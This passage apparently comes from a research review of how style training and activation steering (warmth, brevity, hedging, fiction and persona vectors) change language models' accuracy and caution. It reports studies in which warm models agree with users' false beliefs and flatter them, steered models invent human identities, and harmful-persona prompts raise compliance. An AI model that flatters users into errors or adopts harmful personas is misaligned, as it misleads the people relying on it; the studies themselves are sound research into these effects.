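| Shorter answers | Adjust the error rates for length | The increase in errors fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points |
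| Fine-tuning of any kind | Train three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations | Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower |

These results are evidence against general damage, because most of the warm models could still answer exam questions even though they made more mistakes in conversation. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed deference to the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models appear to have become less likely to contradict people, especially unhappy ones.

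Part of the effect might come from a change in how often the models decline to answer. The researchers excluded answers where a model said it could not help or did not know, except on the disinformation questions. A warm model that attempted more of the hard questions would therefore look less accurate, even if it answered the easier ones equally well. But this does not easily explain why sadness and wrong beliefs widened the gap.

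Warmth also involves more than register. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the full rewriting instructions. The warm instructions call for contractions and a relaxed, informal style, but also for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The cold instructions remove that reassurance and call for concise, direct answers. The warm and cold models therefore differed in empathy and agreeableness as well as formality.

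In one sample answer, the warm version of Mistral Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up and said, "You're absolutely right, and I appreciate you pointing that out," although the user had only asked a question. It then wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded Alex Salmond after Salmond resigned. Validation seems more likely than contractions to have caused this error. Training a model on casual answers that never validate or reassure would help separate the effects of validation from those of casual wording.

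The researchers also used system prompts, which are instructions given before the conversation, to ask three of the models for the same kind of warmth. The losses were smaller and less consistent, but when users stated wrong beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy even when a model's weights don't change.

A warmth direction might have a similar effect, but these experiments don't test one. Researchers could build one with Wang and colleagues' method, which compares activations with and without a fine-tuned add-on. If adding the resulting vector made the original model agree with more false beliefs while its answers stayed coherent, that would be direct evidence that steering can have this effect.

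The harm done by warmth training may also depend on the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They designed training conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, and report improved safety in tests on four models. They did not measure factual accuracy, but their approach raises the possibility that warmth training does less harm when the examples show a model staying warm without giving in.

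### Training for short, less formal answers

A style can also change how often a model gives a definite answer. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to give short Korean answers without lists. The median response length on a set of held-out prompts fell from more than 1,300 characters to 152. Among responses with endings that the software could classify, the share of sentence endings in a formal register fell from 93.9% to 50.9%.

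Han then measured caution with 8,139 questions about social groups. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right response is "unknown". The original model still chose another answer 18.6% of the time.

Han trained more models on the same prompts with different kinds of answers to find out which feature of the training text mattered. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models chose an answer, for three training runs on each kind of answer. A positive number means the models became less cautious.

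| Training answers | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Long answers cut to the length of the short ones | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short answers in the new style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The difference between the short, restyled answers and the original long ones was 2.34 points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.60). The prompts and the training method were the same, so the form of the training text affected caution. However, only one of the three restyled runs showed a clear increase in answering over the model before training, so the evidence that the new style alone reduces caution is weaker than the evidence that the two kinds of training differ.

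Cutting the long answers was meant to isolate the effect of length, but models trained on the shortened answers still wrote long ones, with medians of about 1,300 characters. Cutting also removed much of the cautious language, because it often comes late in an answer. The share of training answers with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%. The result lay between those for the original and the restyled answers, so length, hedging, or both could explain it.

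Han therefore wrote short answers that kept the hedges. This time the models learned to write briefly, with a median of 195 characters, but the three runs differed by 4.23 points, almost twice the difference the experiment was meant to explain. Also, 15.2% of these training answers ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the restyled ones, so hedging was not the only difference. Han concludes that the form of the training text matters but that the experiments can't identify which feature is responsible. The change in register could also be responsible.

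In this experiment, the restyled model guessed more often than models trained on the longer answers, but its accuracy did not fall on questions that included the information needed to answer them. It answered 89.8% of these correctly, compared with 88.2% before training.

Han also measured how often the models warned people about financial risks, such as losing money on an investment, without being asked. The new style reduced the share of required warnings the models gave from 27.6% to 6.1% by a strict count, and from 36.4% to 14.0% by a looser one. Han could not confirm afterwards that every run had used the intended model, so these figures are less certain than those for the social questions.

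Most of this fall could come from length. When Han's prompts asked both models for answers of 100 or 200 characters, there was no clear difference in the share of required warnings they gave. At 400 or 800 characters, the restyled model's share was 3 to 5 points lower, compared with about 22 points lower when the models chose their own length. This fits the length and elaboration account. But a model that usually writes short answers can still give the warnings. After further training on answers that contained them, the restyled model gave 94.5% of them by the strict count, and its median answer on ordinary prompts was still only 204 characters long.

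### Instructions to hedge or write plainly

The most direct way to test a request for caution is to put it in the prompt, although existing results measure completeness more than accuracy. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to prepare for a job interview. They added instructions of the kind a company might use, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one written without the instruction. The table gives the change in GPT-4o's rating of comprehensiveness.

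| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No conversational opening | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedging language | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

*Comprehensiveness* here means how thoroughly an answer covers the topic, including details and examples. It can fall while accuracy improves. Suppose an ordinary answer makes ten claims, two of them false, and a hedged answer makes six, all true. The hedged answer is less comprehensive, but it is 100% accurate rather than 80%. The 26% loss therefore doesn't show that hedging makes a model less accurate. It also doesn't show whether the hedges were in the right places.

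The researchers consider the result for plain language partly confounded. They say the other three instructions put no limits on factual depth, vocabulary, structure or length. A request for plain language restricts vocabulary and may also reasonably be read as a request for less detail, so some of the lost content may be what the user wanted left out.

Even asking for a professional tone made answers less complete, although chat models already write fairly formally. This suggests that an added instruction can disrupt an answer even when it asks for a familiar style. The team found the same problem with rules unrelated to caution or formality, such as a ban on commas or the word "the". They attribute the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because models without that training showed only small and inconsistent losses.

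The experiments with banned punctuation and words include better measures of content. Ten people rated answers from three models without knowing which had been written under a ban. Their ratings for correctness fell by 6.0% to 21.8%, depending on the model, and their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17.4% to 46.9%. Missing information therefore seems to have been the main problem, though correctness also suffered. Separately, only 49.8% of the factual claims in the ordinary answers also appeared in the restricted answers. That figure probably overstates the loss, since a second ordinary answer would also omit some of the claims in the first. Neither the ratings nor the claim check covered the instructions to hedge or write plainly.

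The models could still give most of the missing information. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or "the", Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when the ban was in the original prompt. Mistral 7B's kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen's 59% instead of 13%. If hedging instructions work the same way, a cautious answer may leave out information the model could have given, because the model planned a shorter answer.

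The measured loss also depends on whether the judge compares answers or rates them separately. Under these bans, the comprehensiveness of Llama's answers fell by 23.4% when the judge compared two answers side by side, but their average quality scores fell by only 3.5% when it rated each answer alone. Without a fuller answer for comparison, a judge can mistake a short answer for a complete one. Many steering studies score each output separately, so they could miss content lost when the style changes.

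Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict answer length from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length across five instruction-tuned models. They may have done so partly by detecting a ban in the prompt, which usually leads to a shorter answer. Steering might not have the same effect, but if a style vector did change this early signal of length, a steered answer could lose half its facts even though every claim left in it was true.

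## Does moving a model toward fiction change its standards of truth?

Steering can make a model more theatrical and more likely to claim a human life story. But no published study appears to have steered a model toward fiction and then checked its answers to factual questions. Fiction is a useful case because stories are allowed to contain false statements. Steering a model toward fiction should change how it treats facts if it represents a genre together with its norms, but if it represents only the wording, it should become more literary and stay as accurate as before.

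Writers of fiction are free to invent only inside the story. A novelist can make up a country, but a reader who asks her for the capital of Australia still expects to hear "Canberra". A model that had learned fiction's norms well would invent things inside a story and keep to ordinary standards of truth outside it. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the model is writing a story, so it could lead the model to invent things outside stories too.

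Suppose someone steers a model toward fantasy and asks how long cats live. The invented answers below show three changes that are easy to confuse, though each could happen without the others.

| What changes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Domestic cats usually live for 12 to 18 years." |
| Voice | "Twelve winters, or eighteen if the hearth is warm, and then the cat is gone." |
| Identity (who the model presents itself as) | "I have kept cats in this harbour all my life, and they usually live for 12 to 18 years." |
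| Facts | "Domestic cats usually live for about 300 years." |

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They used five prompts for each of 275 roles, including lawyer, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge decided whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. To get a vector for each role, the team averaged the activations, usually from a middle layer, over the answers that played it.

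In all three models, the main direction of variation among these vectors ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary answers lay near the consultant end. The team defined the *Assistant Axis* as a difference of means:

v = mean(ordinary answers) − mean(vectors for fully played roles).

They also made vectors for 240 character traits and compared them with the axis. In Qwen, the traits at the Assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". "Grounded" describes a manner that the model was imitating, not a norm about evidence, and a model can imitate that manner without being more accurate. The other end of the axis represents the average of many characters, some of whom could be real people, so it isn't purely fictional.

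Steering away from the Assistant changed both voice and identity. To test identity, Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher or lawyer, and asked them questions about themselves. Even in these roles, unsteered models usually identified themselves as AI. In the role of an economist, for example, Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it answered that it came from São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

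The claim about São Paulo is false, but it is weak evidence of a lower standard of truth. The prompt had told Qwen to play an economist, and inventing a birthplace is part of playing that role. A better test would be whether the steered model still got facts about inflation right, but the questions were all about the model itself.

Steering along the axis also changed how models behaved. The team used prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona and then asked for something harmful. Unsteered models complied 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant lowered this rate substantially, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless, and steering away raised it slightly. Distance from the Assistant did not fully determine behavior, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far away, yet models that had just played a demon gave more harmful answers.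 The same could be true of factual accuracy, since a persona far from the Assistant, such as a ghost, can still be careful about historical facts.

Lu and colleagues also ran a knowledge test, but with a method that holds the model near the Assistant. With v scaled to length 1, *activation capping* replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the threshold τ is 2 and an activation's projection onto the axis is 0.5, capping adds 1.5v to raise it to 2. It leaves projections above 2 alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on a set of tests that included MMLU Pro, a general-knowledge exam. This result doesn't show how pushing activations the other way would affect the model's knowledge.

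### Narrative features

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare role-play with storytelling. They collected 42,500 responses from Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. The model answered as itself in some, played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog in others, and wrote a story in the rest. They recorded which of the autoencoder's features were active between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I".

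They kept features that were active often and differed between the settings. For features between turns, they also checked that rewording the prompt did not make the feature disappear. They then steered with each remaining feature, positively and negatively, on 12 test prompts and had an LLM judge describe the effect. They called the features that made text more vivid and literary without adding a particular theme *narrative features*, and found 27 at layer 9, 35 at layer 17 and 30 at layer 22.

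For 11 of these 92 features, negative steering made the model respond as the Assistant again. It might comment on how it would play a character instead of speaking as one. The team measured this shift using the difference in mean activations between ordinary answers and role-play on 40 neutral prompts. For all 11 features, positive steering moved the activations toward role-play and negative steering toward the Assistant.

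A feature can produce some of this movement because its direction overlaps with the one used for measurement. Danilov and colleagues estimated the effect of this overlap from 40 random features and subtracted it. At each feature's best layer, the remaining gap between positive and negative steering was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among random features. Reporting the best layer makes the effect look stronger. The team also picked these 11 features for their effects on the text, so the result may not extend to the other 81.

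In one of their examples, steering changed the model's voice but not its stated identity. With a narrative feature turned up, the model, playing an elven archivist, described her library as a kingdom "of stories, of dust, and of forgotten things". When the researchers asked its name under the same steering without giving it a role, it still identified itself as Gemma, made by Google DeepMind. A different feature, which made the text childlike, led the model to call itself Gemini, another Google model. This is a factual error, but it is a single answer under strong steering, which may have disrupted the model.

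Two of the 11 features seemed to control whether the model spoke as a character, which the team calls *Immersive Simulation Mode*, or described one from outside. One fired in 7.7% of ordinary answers, over 90% of answers for each role-play character, and every story the user had asked for. The other fired in up to 23% of ordinary answers when users expressed stress, and in some of these the model added stage directions or theatrical language. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature became active only after several turns of an emotional conversation. A state associated with fiction can therefore arise when the user hasn't asked for fiction and probably wants accurate answers.

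Role-play characters also kept many features associated with the Assistant, such as one for validating the user's feelings, while story characters had almost none. If care about facts is tied to these features, role-play might preserve more of it than storytelling. Danilov and colleagues did not test this, because they judged voice and persona rather than accuracy.

### Truth inside a story

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from truth within a context, which may be fictional. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novels, although neither Frodo nor the ring exists.

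In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including empirical and fictional ones. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. The model therefore seems to represent accuracy about a story much as it represents accuracy about the world. If it represented everything about Frodo as false, a probe for empirical truth could not separate correct claims about him from incorrect ones. Familiarity could explain part of the result, because correct statements about famous books probably resemble sentences in the training data.

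The effect was different when Ying and colleagues explicitly told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They reversed the labels, so a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the pretence. On this test, a probe that still detected plain truth would have an AUC near 0, and a probe that detected compliance with the pretence would have one near 1. The probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well, so the information was still in the activations.

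Models may also represent two standards of truth at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes earlier research in which linear probes recovered both what a short story's main character believed and what was true in the story.

Known fiction seems to confuse a model about what is real less than new inventions do. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured the probability models gave to a named thing being real rather than fictional. In 25 models, each trained to accept one false fact, the average was 0.988 for real things, 0.063 for matching things from known fiction, and 0.343 for names the researchers had invented. The gap between real and invented things fell from 0.938 in the original model to 0.620 in the trained models.

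*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast by prompting 21 models. The researchers listed 100 statements about fictional cities, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, then asked whether a true statement about a real city was correct. The median model rejected 27% of the true statements it had accepted without the list. When the listed cities had unfamiliar, invented names, it rejected 51% to 53%.

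This is the most direct evidence that fictional material can change factual judgments, but the material was a bare list of claims, not a story. The models could also answer "neither true nor false", which Dies and colleagues counted as a rejection. Many of the rejections may therefore come from models giving the next statement the same status as the listed ones, rather than from false beliefs about a real city.

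### Stories compared with role-play

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reported that a conversation about consciousness inverted Gemma 3 27B's representation of facts on that topic. The paper also tested explicit fiction. In one conversation, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the reply described a civilisation inside the sun, but the factuality probe's output barely changed on the questions that followed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, though still much less than the conversations in which the model itself played a role.

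In one of those conversations, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, although it still answered 95% of general questions correctly. In another, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. The researchers suggest that these changes come from role-playing rather than from a change in what the model knows.

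These results fit a model that keeps a story's claims inside the story but has more trouble when it makes the claims in its own voice. However, there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in content as well as framing. All of this evidence also comes from prompting. Steering a model toward fiction with a vector might not preserve the boundary that an explicit request for a story sets.

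A model can take on a new identity without changing how it treats facts. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to speak as historical figures. It answered 98.4% of questions about its identity in character, but it often withdrew an outdated belief while staying in character. Their more intensive character training made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Some of these denials may be accurate role-play, since a Victorian character could be expected to deny modern science. The study used fictional characters such as Gandalf only as controls.

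### Removing narrative features

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, came closest to testing whether storytelling affects accuracy, but they removed narrative features instead of adding them. They rated how narrative each text was from 1 to 5 by averaging scores for characters, the sequence of events and the world described. Then they looked for neurons and sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose with this rating in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

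Switching these components off made narrative texts harder for the models to predict and had less effect on other texts. In the two larger models, removing the features also made generated text less narrative. Removing them impaired the models' ability to choose a story's ending or answer questions about a narrative more than removing random features did, but caused no comparable loss on a test of elementary science.

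Liu and colleagues also tested the idea that models invent facts for the same reason people embellish stories, to fill gaps and make the account coherent. If narrative features cause these inventions, removing those features should make false answers less likely. The results were mixed across TruthfulQA and two benchmarks that check whether a response agrees with supplied information.

This counts against a strong, general link between storytelling and factual error, but it is limited evidence about fiction. Narrative also includes memoirs and some news reports, which readers expect to be true. In addition, narrative features are probably almost inactive when a model answers a plain science question, so removing them could hardly change the answer. Turning them up could still have an effect.

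## Can the style be changed while the norms are kept?

No published study appears to have changed a model's register while checking whether its replies still hedge in the right places, cite real sources and get the facts right. Researchers have tried to separate one style from another, such as conciseness from expertise, with mixed results. Their experiments mostly measure how a reply sounds, and the few that measure accuracy use general exam-style tests.

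Separating a style from a norm would show that the model doesn't have a single representation for both. Suppose vector a raises formality by 2 and caution by 1, and vector b raises formality by 1 and caution by 2. If their effects add up, steering with 2a − b raises formality by 3 and leaves caution unchanged. A single representation would make this impossible, because every vector would change formality and caution in the same ratio. A failure to separate them is harder to interpret, because the vectors may be crude or the text may not have room for both qualities. A one-sentence reply, for example, has little room for a reference.

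### Concise replies and perceived expertise

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used prompts to study how styles affect one another. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked 12 words that researchers often use to request a style: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B then answered the opening messages of 200 conversations, half tasks and half everyday talk. Each prompt either asked for one of the styles or did not mention style.

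Qwen3-8B compared each styled reply with a neutral one and chose which showed more of each of the 12 qualities, such as expertise and politeness. It could not declare a tie, so a win rate of 50% means the request made no difference. Averaged over the three models, replies to a request for conciseness won only 25.6% of the time on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for empathy made replies seem more impartial (57.6%), but asking for impartiality made them seem less empathetic (40.1%).

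The judge assessed perceived expertise without correct answers to check against, so its judgements don't measure accuracy. Cho and colleagues illustrate the difference between expert and neutral replies with two descriptions of superconducting qubits, a component of some quantum computers. The expert one mentions the Josephson effect and the "transmon regime", while the neutral one calls them a computer part that uses cold temperatures and electricity, which is vague but not false. The judge may also have favoured longer replies, since the concise ones were usually shorter and the comparison did not control for length.

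### Attempts to restore what a style removes

Cho and colleagues chose five cases in which a requested style weakened another quality. They tried to restore that quality by asking for both the style and the quality in the prompt, and by steering with a vector for the weakened quality. They built each vector by having the model choose between a styled reply and a neutral one, then taking the difference in mean activations between the two choices.

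Each cell gives two win rates against neutral replies, first for the requested style and then for the weakened quality.

| Requested style and weakened quality | Model | Style requested alone | Both requested | Steered with a vector for the weakened quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | Llama 3 | 81.2%, 28.1% | 48.2%, 70.9% | 36.7%, 66.0% |
| Efficient, helpful | Llama 3 | 53.2%, 29.1% | 39.4%, 94.5% | 31.5%, 94.1% |
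| Curious, empathetic | Llama 3 | 82.2%, 43.8% | 93.4%, 87.8% | 94.0%, 82.0% |
| Engaging, impartial | Qwen3 | 98.2%, 30.4% | 99.0%, 48.4% | 94.8%, 47.4% |
| Polite, efficient | Qwen3 | 69.7%, 44.0% | 98.3%, 64.1% | 95.9%, 45.9% |

Both repairs restored expertise but lost conciseness. Asking for expertise alone gave 47.9% for conciseness and 70.9% for expertise, almost the same as asking for both, so adding the request for conciseness had practically no effect. The vector might have done less harm at a lower strength or a different layer, since the team chose the layer that improved expertise most.

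It isn't clear how much conciseness the vector removed. The paper's main text says the steered model was still asked to be concise, but the algorithm in the appendix uses a prompt with no style request. If the appendix is right, the 36.7% shows only that a model steered toward expertise is not concise by default.

Curiosity and empathy rose together, so a side effect doesn't always mean that two styles conflict. Oddly, a vector for efficiency made replies much more polite but hardly more efficient, which suggests that either the vector represented or the judge measured something other than efficiency.

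Conciseness is also a poor stand-in for register. A short reply has less room for hedges and references, but an informal reply can be as long as a formal one and hedge just as clearly. For example, "we're not sure this works" expresses doubt as clearly as "the efficacy of this approach remains uncertain".

### Steering toward casual and cautious text together

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a norm. It steered three small open models toward combinations of five tones: cautious, expert, casual, concise and empathetic. The cautious tone calls for hedging and acknowledging uncertainty, and the expert tone calls for technical terms and research citations. The casual tone calls for contractions and simple language, and its opposite is stiff and formal.

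In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for concise and expert had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding both would make each partly undo the other. Ghasemi and colleagues rotate the activation instead. They split it into a part h_in, which lies in the space spanned by the chosen tones' directions, and a remainder h_rest. Then they replace it with

h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_rest,

where ‖h_in‖ is the length of h_in and t is a vector of length 1 that points toward the tones the activation currently opposes. Suppose the first two coordinates of an activation measure casualness and caution, and the activation is (−3, −4, 7). The method turns it into (3, 4, 7), which has the same length and the same third coordinate. If an activation already points toward both tones, the method leaves it alone.

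For pairs of tones, rotation raised GPT-4o-mini's average rating of the target tones by 0.9 to 1.4 points out of 10, depending on the model, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 when the vectors were added. For three tones at once, rotation raised it by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. These averages cover every combination, so they don't show how well "casual and cautious" worked. Ghasemi and colleagues report one related case, in which they made Llama 3.2 3B more casual and less expert, but this weakens the signs of a norm instead of keeping the norm while the style changes.

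The experiment also measured only the visible signs of caution and sourcing. The rotation adds caution whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong, and the judge did not look up any citations. Accuracy on six short tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, mostly stayed within three points of the unsteered model's.

### Making vectors orthogonal

A more direct way to protect a norm is to remove its direction from the style vector. If v is the style vector and n is the direction for the norm, the corrected vector is

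v′ = v − ((v · n)/(n · n))n.

This makes v′ *orthogonal* to n, meaning at right angles to it. For example, if v = (3, 4) and n = (0, 1), then v′ = (3, 0). Adding v′ leaves the norm's coordinate unchanged at the steering layer.

Later layers can still change the norm. Suppose they add half of the first coordinate to the second. The corrected vector (3, 0) then becomes (3, 1.5). To prevent this, one would have to remove the direction that later layers turn into the norm, which here is (0.5, 1). Removing it from (3, 4) leaves (0.8, −0.4), which later layers turn into (0.8, 0). The norm now stays fixed, but the effect on style falls from 3 to 0.8. In a real model, this correction would work only to the extent that the later layers behave linearly.

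Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the simpler kind of correction on vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits. Subtracting one vector from another treats them unequally, because the first vector keeps its direction while the others change. In their strictest condition, they therefore adjusted all five vectors together until every pair was at right angles. They steered two models in both directions along each vector, and GPT-4o-mini rated all five traits in the resulting text from 1 to 5.

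The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down for Llama 3 8B, so the largest possible change is 4 points.

| Steered trait | Change with original vectors | Largest change in another trait | Change with orthogonal vectors | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
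| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With orthogonal vectors, the side effects were still nearly as large as the intended effects. Ong and colleagues likewise found that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to their side effects. Fluency also fell. For text steered toward openness, it dropped from 5.0 in the group's earlier work to about 4.4. Some of the side effects may come from the judge, because a calm, friendly reply can look both less neurotic and more agreeable even if the model represents those traits separately.

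*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* found that vectors for five traits all mainly made an AI agent more autonomous. The vectors were already almost orthogonal, with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.086, so removing the remaining overlap could hardly have separated their effects.

But interference isn't always large. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering toward nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, by only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. This result covers one pair of traits, but it shows that vectors that are only roughly orthogonal can sometimes have fairly separate effects.

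Results also differ on whether making vectors orthogonal weakens steering. Bhandari and colleagues found that orthogonal vectors steered about as strongly as the originals, whereas *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), earlier work from the same group, reports that strict orthogonality made steering much less effective. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead learns each new vector from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. This greatly reduced the overlap between vectors, and the paper reports stronger control with less damage to fluency than simply adding vectors together.

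### Limiting collateral damage

Instead of protecting one named norm, a method can try to disturb everything else as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how far the new activation x must point in the target direction and keep its length the same as that of the original activation h. Among the activations that meet both conditions, they look for the one with the least *collateral damage*,

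J = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h).

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from the model's activations on ordinary text, so changes along heavily used directions carry a larger penalty. If Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the penalty for moving one unit is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the method would make most of its change along the second axis.

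In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on each of six tests fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations below −0.9. These correlations may exaggerate how well J identifies harmful changes, because the team varied the steering strength, and stronger steering tends to both increase damage and reduce accuracy.

The method was tested on a safety-related behaviour, not a style. At the same level of steering success, it was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector. But it was only about as accurate as a plain rotation, which also preserves the activation's length but ignores Σ. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, average accuracy was 65.7% with the new method and 66.0% with the rotation, and accuracy on TruthfulQA was 53.5% and 54.0%. These differences are negligible with only 100 questions per test, so most of the advantage over adding a vector probably comes from keeping the length fixed.

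In principle, a researcher could use the method to protect a norm such as hedging, by setting Σ to give extra weight to a hedging direction and so heavily penalize changes along it. Nguyen and colleagues did not try this, and it would have the same problem as orthogonal vectors, because Σ measures changes at the steering layer and not in the finished answer.

### Steering through three attention heads

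Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the *attention heads* that produce a persona and steered there instead of in the residual stream. The residual stream mixes information about facts, style and everything else, so a vector added to it can disturb all of it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and each adds its own vector to the stream.

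The study used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing information), humorous, passionate and "loser". For each, it measured the difference in mean activations between responses with and without the persona, at many points in the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of this difference changed sharply after the attention heads of layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change came at layer 14.

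To find out which heads in that layer were responsible, they scored each head by

s = c · m,

where c is the head's contribution to the persona vector and m is the sum of all the heads' contributions. If two heads contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), then m = (4, 0) and their scores are 12 and 4. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them *style modulation heads*.

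When Qwen was prompted to adopt a persona, switching off high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 quickly weakened the persona, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Switching off random heads did not weaken the persona.

Steering only the three heads also preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. The team measured how strongly each method could express or suppress a persona while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or higher. Steering the heads had the strongest effect in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For adding humour to Qwen, it scored 60.7, against 17.8 and 29.6 for steering at two points in the residual stream.

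When the team steered the residual stream, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Stable scores on such tests, like those in *ORBIT*, therefore don't show that a steered model's ordinary answers are still sound.

None of the six personas is a register, but one of them, hallucination, is close to the opposite of care about facts. The same three heads contributed most to humour and to hallucination, so a norm and a manner can share components. The two could still be separate within those heads, because a head can write different vectors. In Llama, steering toward hallucination worked better through the residual stream than through the heads (56.3 against 38.5), which suggests that hallucination depends on more than the heads that control manner. The team didn't measure whether adding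 humour through the heads changed how often the model hallucinated. Their coherence rating counted hallucinations, but combined them with clarity and confusion in a single score.
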